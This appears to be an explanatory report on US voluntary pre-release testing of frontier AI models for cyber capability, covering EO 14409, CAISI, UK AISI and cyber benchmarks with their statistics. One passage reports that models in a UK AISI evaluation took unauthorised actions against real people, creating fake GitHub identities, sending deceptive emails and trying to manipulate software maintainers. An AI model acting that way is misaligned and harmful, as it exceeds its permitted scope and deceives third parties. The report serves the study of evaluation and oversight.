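# Voluntary testing and threat sharing for frontier AI, and who shapes the resulting standards

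## How voluntary testing and threat sharing for frontier AI came about

Under voluntary testing and threat sharing for frontier AI, the companies that build the most capable AI models let outside evaluators, usually from government, examine a model before its release. The companies also share the software flaws and threats they find. In the United States, both practices rest mainly on Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. No developer has to take part. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but much of what agencies have built under it is not public. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Part of what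 outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed officials and company staff who talked to reporters.

### Frontier models and software flaws

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. The definition is relative, and the models that meet it change quickly. About a month after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities. EO 14409 uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model that the Director of the National Security Agency has found to meet a classified threshold of cyber capability. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot work out which models meet it.

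In this debate, cyber capability largely means skill at finding and using vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its makers never intended, such as crash, leak data or give them control of the machine. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake. Defenders and attackers both start by reading code to look for mistakes, so a tool that speeds up the search speeds it up for both. Defenders must then write a patch, check that it breaks nothing, and get it onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without the patch. Attackers therefore have less left to do after the search if everyone gets a capable model on the same day. If defenders get it some weeks earlier, they can fix vulnerabilities before attackers are able to search for them at the same speed.

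Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's own developers. They included flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser, and the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. The company described three cases:

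- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which a great deal of software uses to encode and decode video, sat in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching the problem.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that most of the world's servers run, the model chained several flaws together and went from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

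The maintainers had patched all three flaws by the day of the announcement, so other people can check them. Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash for many of the unpatched flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that doesn't reveal its contents but lets its owner prove later that the document existed at the time. The only support for the total of "thousands" at that point was Anthropic's own statement.

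Anthropic gave access to the model only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The company wrote that wider release would have to wait for better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. Anthropic has since made restricted access a standing system, opening three tiers for qualifying security professionals on 6 October, and is moving the Glasswing members into one of them.

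### Testing before release

In pre-deployment evaluation, people outside the company test a finished or nearly finished model while the developer can still change it, hold it back or limit who gets it. The US government was doing this before EO 14409, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The public version of a model refuses many harmful requests, so testing it measures its refusals as much as its abilities. These versions let evaluators see what someone might get out of the model after defeating its safeguards. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and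 the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

A developer may release a model to a few chosen organisations first and to the public later, so "release" can mean either moment. Under EO 14409, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get the model ahead of wider release. Press accounts usually shorten this to 30 days before release, as in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In either case the test is not a permit, because the order rules out using it to create any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

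Threat sharing begins once a model, or a person using one, has found something. Whoever finds a flaw in someone else's software has to tell the maintainer, who may receive the same report many times if several AI developers, banks and agencies scan the same code. A clearinghouse collects reports from many parties, checks and merges them, and passes on what each recipient needs. Gold Eagle is the US clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) listed reducing duplicate scanning among Gold Eagle's purposes.

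### The bodies involved

Four parts of the US government recur throughout. The National Security Agency (NSA), in the Department of War, gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, and its director decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps critical infrastructure operators defend theirs. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle and, as American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* points out, is also the government's lead cyber partner to banks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, houses CAISI, which is industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. Sources from October 2026 call CAISI "CAISSI".

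The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In the same year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which member companies exchange safety practices and information about threats.

### From the Mythos announcement to the White House Accord

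Trump opposed most of this when he returned to office in January 2025. On his first day he rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses. Some testing continued. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

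By early May 2026 the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios described Mythos as the first model to "trigger panic". It reported that people at the leading AI companies said they were cooperating, and that the companies saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures. Its account relies heavily on unnamed sources. EO 14409 mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic, so the case that Mythos triggered the order is based on timing and on reporting of this kind. The case is still strong, because the order deals mostly with finding and patching software flaws and with testing models for cyber skill, subjects Anthropic had raised eight weeks earlier.

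In late May the White House had a draft of the order ready and had invited AI executives to the signing, but it cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. The order he signed in June was almost the same, except that the period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30. Lennett does not claim that the campaign caused this reduction.

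The main events of 2026 run as follows.

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to selected organisations.
- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June: Trump signs EO 14409.
- 14 July: the White House announces Gold Eagle, on the date given in K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).
- 3 August: the White House confirms that the voluntary testing framework is complete but does not disclose its contents, as reported in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
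- 29 September: Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes.
- 4 October: Trump names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal AI task force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026).
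- 3 December: members of the task force meet the six companies to set dates for carrying out the Accord, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Four meanings of "standard"

A standard is a shared rule for how people measure or do something. In arguments about frontier AI the word covers four things that are easy to confuse:

- A method of measurement is a rule for running a test: which tasks, which tools the model may use, how long it has, and what counts as success. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, is a benchmark.
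- A capability threshold is the score or ability at which a model gets different treatment.
- A required safeguard is a protection that a developer must have in place, for instance a filter that blocks requests for working exploits.
- A legal duty is an obligation that a court or a regulator can enforce.

One test can contribute to all four. In an invented example, an evaluator collects 100 old programs, each with one known flaw, gives a model two hours on each, and counts a success whenever the model produces a working exploit. Those rules are the method of measurement. The model succeeds on 62 programs, which puts it over the threshold of 60 that officials have chosen. Under the government's policy, the developer of any model over the threshold must install a filter against exploit requests, which is the required safeguard. If the legislature then passes a statute that fines developers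 for releasing such a model without the filter, they also have a legal duty.

If the evaluator cuts the time from two hours to one, the model might succeed on only 55 programs. The threshold, the policy and the statute would be unchanged, but none of them would apply to this model any more, because of a technical choice that few people outside the field would notice.

In the American arrangements of 2026, different parties control each of these things. Under EO 14409, several agencies develop the classified process for measuring cyber capability and set the threshold, and the NSA director determines which models meet it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Safeguards fall mostly under the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly to establish standards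 and best practices themselves. EO 14409 creates no legal duties for developers. The binding instructions it provides for are CISA's directives on cyber defence, which apply to civilian federal agencies.

Reports seldom specify which meaning of "standards" they intend. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the "standards guiding those evaluations" as classified, referring to the method of measurement. CBS News wrote in September that it was unclear what standards the government was asking companies to meet, which suggests a threshold or a safeguard. In the published order, though, crossing the threshold makes a model a covered frontier model rather than a failed one, and its developer may then offer the government access to it. The "minimum internal standards" that the White House announced after the December meeting,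 with a deadline of 31 January 2027, are safeguards that apply to the companies' own internal controls.

The claim that AI companies are writing their own standards can thus be largely right about safeguards under the Accord but wrong about the cyber threshold, which the government formally decides. The public record does not show whether the claim is right about the method of measurement. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the testing framework, but the order lists the framework and the classified benchmarking process separately, so those comments are not evidence that the companies influenced the benchmarking.

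## How a model is submitted, tested and designated

The government's formal control over the cyber threshold rests on Section 3 of EO 14409, which is less than two pages long. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of AI models and a voluntary framework for dealing with their developers. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the CISA director). They had to consult the president's science and technology adviser, the Commerce Department (through the NIST director) and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. CAISI does not appear in the order, although OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving it unreleased models to test since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a think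 tank, points out.

With the measuring process classified and the framework unpublished, the order is the only official account of the route a model takes.

### From first contact to trusted partners

The developer starts the process by asking the government whether a model meets the designation of covered frontier model. It can ask while the model is still "under development", before training is over. Section 3 gives agencies no way to demand a model that the developer has not offered.

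The government then assesses the model with the classified benchmark. The Federal Register text specifies only that the assessment covers "advanced cyber capabilities" and leaves the tasks, scoring and threshold to the agencies. A developer has no guarantee of seeing its own result, because the agencies share assessments only as they think appropriate. A developer that disagrees with its result also cannot rely on the order in court, because the closing provisions rule out any enforceable right against the government. Five Democratic senators asked in a letter of 3 August what appeal or remedy developers would have, according to Campus Technology.

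This sequence has a gap because Section 3 provides for government access to models that are already covered, yet the government can hardly find out whether a model is covered without testing it. The developer might hand the model over earlier for that test, the NSA might run the benchmark in the first days of the access period, or company staff with security clearances might run it themselves. The public text is consistent with all three. The gap matters to developers because the order lists its protections (for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against the risk of insider leaks) only where it deals with access to covered models.

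The NSA director makes the determination and must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, the CISA director and others in the Department of War, but doesn't need their agreement. The list omits Commerce and the Treasury, which helps build the benchmark. The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. It refers to "such a determination", but the only determination mentioned up to that point is of the threshold itself, not whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and criticises the combination.

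Designation makes a model eligible for the remaining steps but does not restrict it. In those steps, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 gives some idea of who might qualify. It instructs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators (such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities) get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

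The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The firm advises infrastructure companies that want to be chosen to approach the agencies early, which is sensible given that the qualifications are not public. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The Center for American Progress is more critical in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which describes a hypothetical administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. That would be hard to reconcile with the order's stated purpose, and there is no evidence that anything similar has happened. Still, without published criteria or a public list of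 partners, outsiders would have trouble detecting even much milder favouritism.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows what a partner stage can look like, although it took place before the framework was finished. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to what it called a small group of trusted partners. In the announcement, which the Center for American Progress quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who chose the partners. The wider launch followed about two weeks later, on 9 July.

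### The 30-day window

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is one of the trusted partners. Many reports use a different date. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, both count back from public release. Campus Technology and A&O Shearman follow the wording of the order.

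Counting the window back from early release rather than public release can make a large difference. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to 50 banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. Under the order, government access can begin on 1 September, a month before the banks get the model and three months before the public does. If the window ran back from public release, it would open on 1 November, when the banks would already have been using the model for a month. Officials would then be too late to have a say in which banks got it or to patch government systems before anyone outside had the model.

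Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days of access would still comply with the order. Semafor's *View* describes developers as being asked to submit models 30 days before release, which turns the maximum into a fixed period. The public text doesn't cover what happens to the government's access once the partners have theirs. For a model released to the public without a partner stage, it also gives no date from which to count the 30 days. The framework may settle both points.

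### What sources report about the August framework

The fullest account of the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the day White House staff went through the document with selected companies. Its sources, all unnamed, said the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks.

This definition differs from the order's, which covers models that meet a classified threshold of cyber capability. A model could be well short of the state of the art in general and still be very good at writing exploits. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons, which the order's benchmark does not measure. The most likely explanation is that developers use the framework's definition to judge roughly which models to submit, and the NSA then applies the classified threshold to those,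 but none of the sources confirms this.

The definition excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can download and run a copy. According to Axios, the framework also states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and nothing technical prevents testing an open model in the weeks before its developer publishes it. The case for testing is arguably stronger for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared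 to have government approval. She also notes that the excluded models include those that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases of Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American programme would have had little influence over those releases in any case.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they intend to release, rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Nolan writes that this is roughly how things already worked in July. Test results from a near-final version apply to the product, while an early checkpoint may be much weaker than the finished model and may behave differently after further training. The drawback is that a developer has fewer ways to fix a serious problem found three weeks before launch than one found three months earlier, and its own staff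 may have been using the model all along.

During the review, the submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had access, and, according to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". It is unclear whose employees these are. Nolan takes the sentence to suggest that a developer's own staff could not freely use their model while the government evaluated it. That would be a substantial rule, because it would limit internal deployment (a company's use of its own unreleased models), which earlier governance proposals had mostly left alone. But the sentence could equally refer to government employees, in which case the rule would be an ordinary precaution against theft. The second reading fits the order better, since the insider-risk protections in Section 3 are conditions on the government's access.

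Semafor, citing *Politico*, reports that the reviews would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. Campus Technology, also citing *Politico*, reports that the White House accepted that developers could continue A/B testing, in which they compare two versions of a model, without government interference. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent the draft out for comment, so that office probably coordinated the drafting.

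Some of these claims have better support than others. Nolan had her own source for the claim that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and several outlets report that open models are excluded. She relies on Axios for the rules on storage, logs and staff access. No official has confirmed any of these claims on the record.

### What the government has not disclosed

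The companies at the briefing did not come away with a full picture either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published three days later, listed what they still did not know:

- how to approach the government with a model
- how long a review would take
- what officials hoped to learn from it
- who would review the model or have access to it

It added that the framework "operationalized" the ideas of national security risk and state-of-the-art capability without defining them. This may mean that officials have a procedure for deciding these questions but no written test. Campus Technology reported that the White House was still settling what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. It is also unknown who the trusted partners are and whether any foreign government can be one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that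 the European Union declined to comment on this and the United Kingdom did not reply.

The administration chose to keep the framework secret. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, and a White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. The best reason for keeping the tests themselves secret, given by Campus Technology, is that detailed offensive benchmarks would help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Semafor concedes that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence, but argues that it is no cause for fear. It says nobody expects the exercise to certify a model as truly safe, and that its real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could help with offensive cyber capabilities and defences, which a government would want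 to keep private anyway. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that are both secret and voluntary.

The risk of helping attackers is a convincing reason to withhold the test questions and probably the threshold. It does little to justify withholding the length of a review, the criteria for partners or the meaning of "state-of-the-art", since none of these would help anyone break into a computer. The head-start argument would justify keeping results private, but not hiding the procedure from a developer that has to decide whether to take part.

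In a letter of 3 August, the senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In September CBS News reported that neither the companies nor the government had to disclose results, or whether a company had taken part. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described the framework as still unreleased on 13 October. No official text or leaked copy appears to have surfaced by early December. According to Reuters, the White House statement after the 3 December meeting dealt with the Accord's auditors and board committees.

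The known details of actual submissions come from developers that chose to disclose them. Google said in July that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News. His remark does not establish which agency ran the tests, how long they took or whether the NSA director designated Astra as a covered frontier model.

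### CAISI's agreements

The older American route is through CAISI. President Biden's 2023 executive order led to its creation as a small unit to write standards for new models and test them before release (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing agreements with CAISI. Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

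These agreements are broader than Section 3. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capability, while Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the agreements cover a model's effects on national security and public safety in general, and that CAISI can keep testing a model after its release. Their effects are more limited, because CAISI does not designate models or choose partners. It gives the developer an outside opinion from people who know things the developer may not, which Microsoft's Natasha Crampton gave as the reason a company that already tests its own models would sign up. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests, and that the agreements could help by giving it more resources.

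CAISI used to publish some of its findings. It had stopped by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources said officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put EO 14409 into effect. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

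How the two routes fit together is uncertain. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the new framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, which suggests that it was modeled on CAISI's work. When Altman discussed the Astra review, he also mentioned working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", so it is plausible that CAISI took part in that review, though he did not say so.

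### British and industry-run testing

The UK AI Security Institute works much as CAISI does. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. The institute's researchers design and run their own tests, report the results to the developer and the British government, and publish some of them. The institute is not a regulator and can't stop a release.

In July 2026 the institute ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous cyber activity. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They set up fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the maintainers of real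 software. The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and should not be counted as separate incidents, and it began building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. Testing a model without its usual protections puts outsiders at risk, so secure, logged environments of the kind reported for the American framework protect them as well as the developer's trade secrets. The public learned about this failure because the institute disclosed it, but EO 14409 would not require anyone to disclose a similar one.

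AILuminate is an industry-run alternative. MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies, chip makers and academics, released the benchmark's first full version in December 2024. It measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons gives developers practice prompts but keeps the official ones hidden so that nobody can train a model on them. Other AI models judge the responses, and the chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based largely on how it compares with a set of existing models.

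AILuminate therefore measures something different from what the government programmes measure. It tests how often a product's safeguards fail, while an evaluator looking for dangerous capability wants the safeguards off. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request could earn a high grade and still be able to write exploits for anyone who got past the refusals.

| Programme | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad result |
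|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14409 | Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting the White House and NIST | Undisclosed; officials from several agencies reportedly take part in the review | The government, plus developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The NSA director can designate the model as covered. The developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access and help choose trusted partners. The order gives no power to block release. |
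| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with help from other agencies | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies' staff | The developer and the government; the public saw some reports until CAISI stopped publishing in 2026 | No formal consequence; the developer decides what to change |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | The developer and the British government; the public sees a selection | No formal consequence; the institute can advise changes |
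| MLCommons AILuminate | Working groups of company staff, academics and other specialists | MLCommons, with AI models as judges | The public sees the grades of systems that MLCommons lists | A low grade, which customers may or may not care about |

A bad result does not legally stop a release under any of the four routes. The Section 3 route is the only one in which a result changes a model's official status, and it is also the one the public knows least about. AILuminate's hazard categories and grading scale, by contrast, are public, and only its official prompts are hidden. The agencies could similarly keep the cyber tasks and the threshold classified but publish who runs the tests, how long a review lasts and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

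## What a cyber benchmark measures and how a threshold is set

The benchmark behind the NSA director's designations is classified, so outsiders cannot see its tasks. Other evaluators have described their own cyber tests in some detail, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive security skills. They use three main kinds of test: isolated security puzzles, work on flaws in real software, and attacks on simulated networks. The classified benchmark could contain any of these, and the choice matters because each kind leaves out a different part of a real attack.

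### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

The puzzles, called capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, come from competitions for human hackers. An evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or system, and the AI model has to exploit the weakness to read it. Scoring is simple because the string the model submits either matches or doesn't. AISI has 96 of these tasks, covering skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded novices to expert tasks that require at least ten years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time,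 according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

A puzzle tests one skill at a time in a small setting built to be solvable. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons AISI moved on to building simulated networks. The puzzles have also become too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved, on every attempt, all six puzzles that AISI thinks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Once several models score close to 100%, the test can no longer rank them or show how far above a threshold they are.

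Tests on real software come closer to the work that made Mythos Preview famous. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, evaluators give the model one of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The score depends on how far the model gets, from triggering a crash, to reading and writing memory it should not be able to access, to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI (2026) and AISI used ExploitBench in a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average. The benchmark does not test whether a model can find a vulnerability, since evaluators provide one at the start.

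Irregular's FrontierCyber requires the model to search for flaws itself. The model gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no flaw planted in it, and a goal that the evaluator can verify. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study the company carried out with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the process, including one in a widely used database system. A failure on this kind of test is hard to interpret, because the product may have had no flaw within reach. Conditions can also be easier than those a real attacker would face. For one browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the content sandbox, which confines a hijacked web page. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

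Finding a flaw is also only part of a defender's job. The British government ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier models to scan its public code. It warned in *When AI leaves the lab* that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can sustain a long attack. The evaluator builds a set of machines with a chain of weaknesses, and the model has to get from one to the next, remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes. When a model stalls, AISI often cannot tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of its plan. Most ranges have no defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an open set of ranges, reports that AI systems under defensive pressure set off honeypots (decoys that alert the defenders) and left other warning signs.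 Their performance also varied when the researchers repeated the same test.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's internal network. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections), and the attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that it reads or writes) per run.

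In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs. The April version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office IT section.

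By July, four closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to CAISI, and the best of them succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. AISI's blog index lists no newer result on this range up to late October.

The two Mythos Preview results come from different versions of a model with the same name, which creates a practical problem for designation. AISI noted that later iterations can change capability estimates without a new release. A designation decision about one checkpoint may therefore be out of date when the developer ships the next, which supports the White House's reported preference for near-final versions.

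The range is easier than a real company network. The model starts with network access, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. No staff or security software tries to stop it, it faces no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers made sure the range can be completed. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

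### What ten runs can establish

A model's true success rate is the share of runs it would complete if the evaluator could repeat the test indefinitely. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the limits of the 95% interval are

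(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the margin 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%, so the two intervals overlap between about 31% and 60%. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally skilled, their nine successes would still be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The May result on The Last Ones alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The completed runs on Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to finish, make a real improvement much more likely.

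Suppose officials have to turn these results into designations. Both versions of Mythos Preview are over the threshold if the rule is "any success in ten runs", but only the newer one is if the rule is "at least half". Luck can make either rule misclassify a model. Under the second rule, a model with a true success rate of 30% reaches five successes in about 15% of ten-run tests, and a model with a true rate of 60% falls short of five in about 17%.

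Extra testing affects the two rules differently. It reduces errors under the "at least half" rule. With 40 runs, a model whose true success rate is 30% reaches half less than 1% of the time. Under the "any success" rule, however, each extra run is another chance for a model to be designated. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and an 87% chance in 40. If the rule doesn't fix the number of runs, testers could decide the outcome by choosing how many to do.

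Forty runs would not be prohibitively expensive. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so forty would cost about $3,400, although newer models may cost more and a full evaluation covers many tasks. Evaluators can also reduce the number of runs. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that keeps repeating tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops early on the others. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, it eliminated 57% to 97% of the trials. The method is less quick to stop with weak models, for which rare successes matter most.

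The Last Ones is a single network, so more runs on it would not show how results differ on other networks. The Wilson interval covers only chance variation between runs, and the differences between networks may well be larger. AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its puzzles because it has so few ranges.

CAISI deals with this partly by combining several benchmarks. Its approach is inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. A threshold on this scale would depend less on the quirks of one range, but the estimate would still depend on the quality of the tests. Kimi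 K3's overall score had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone.

### What else changes a score

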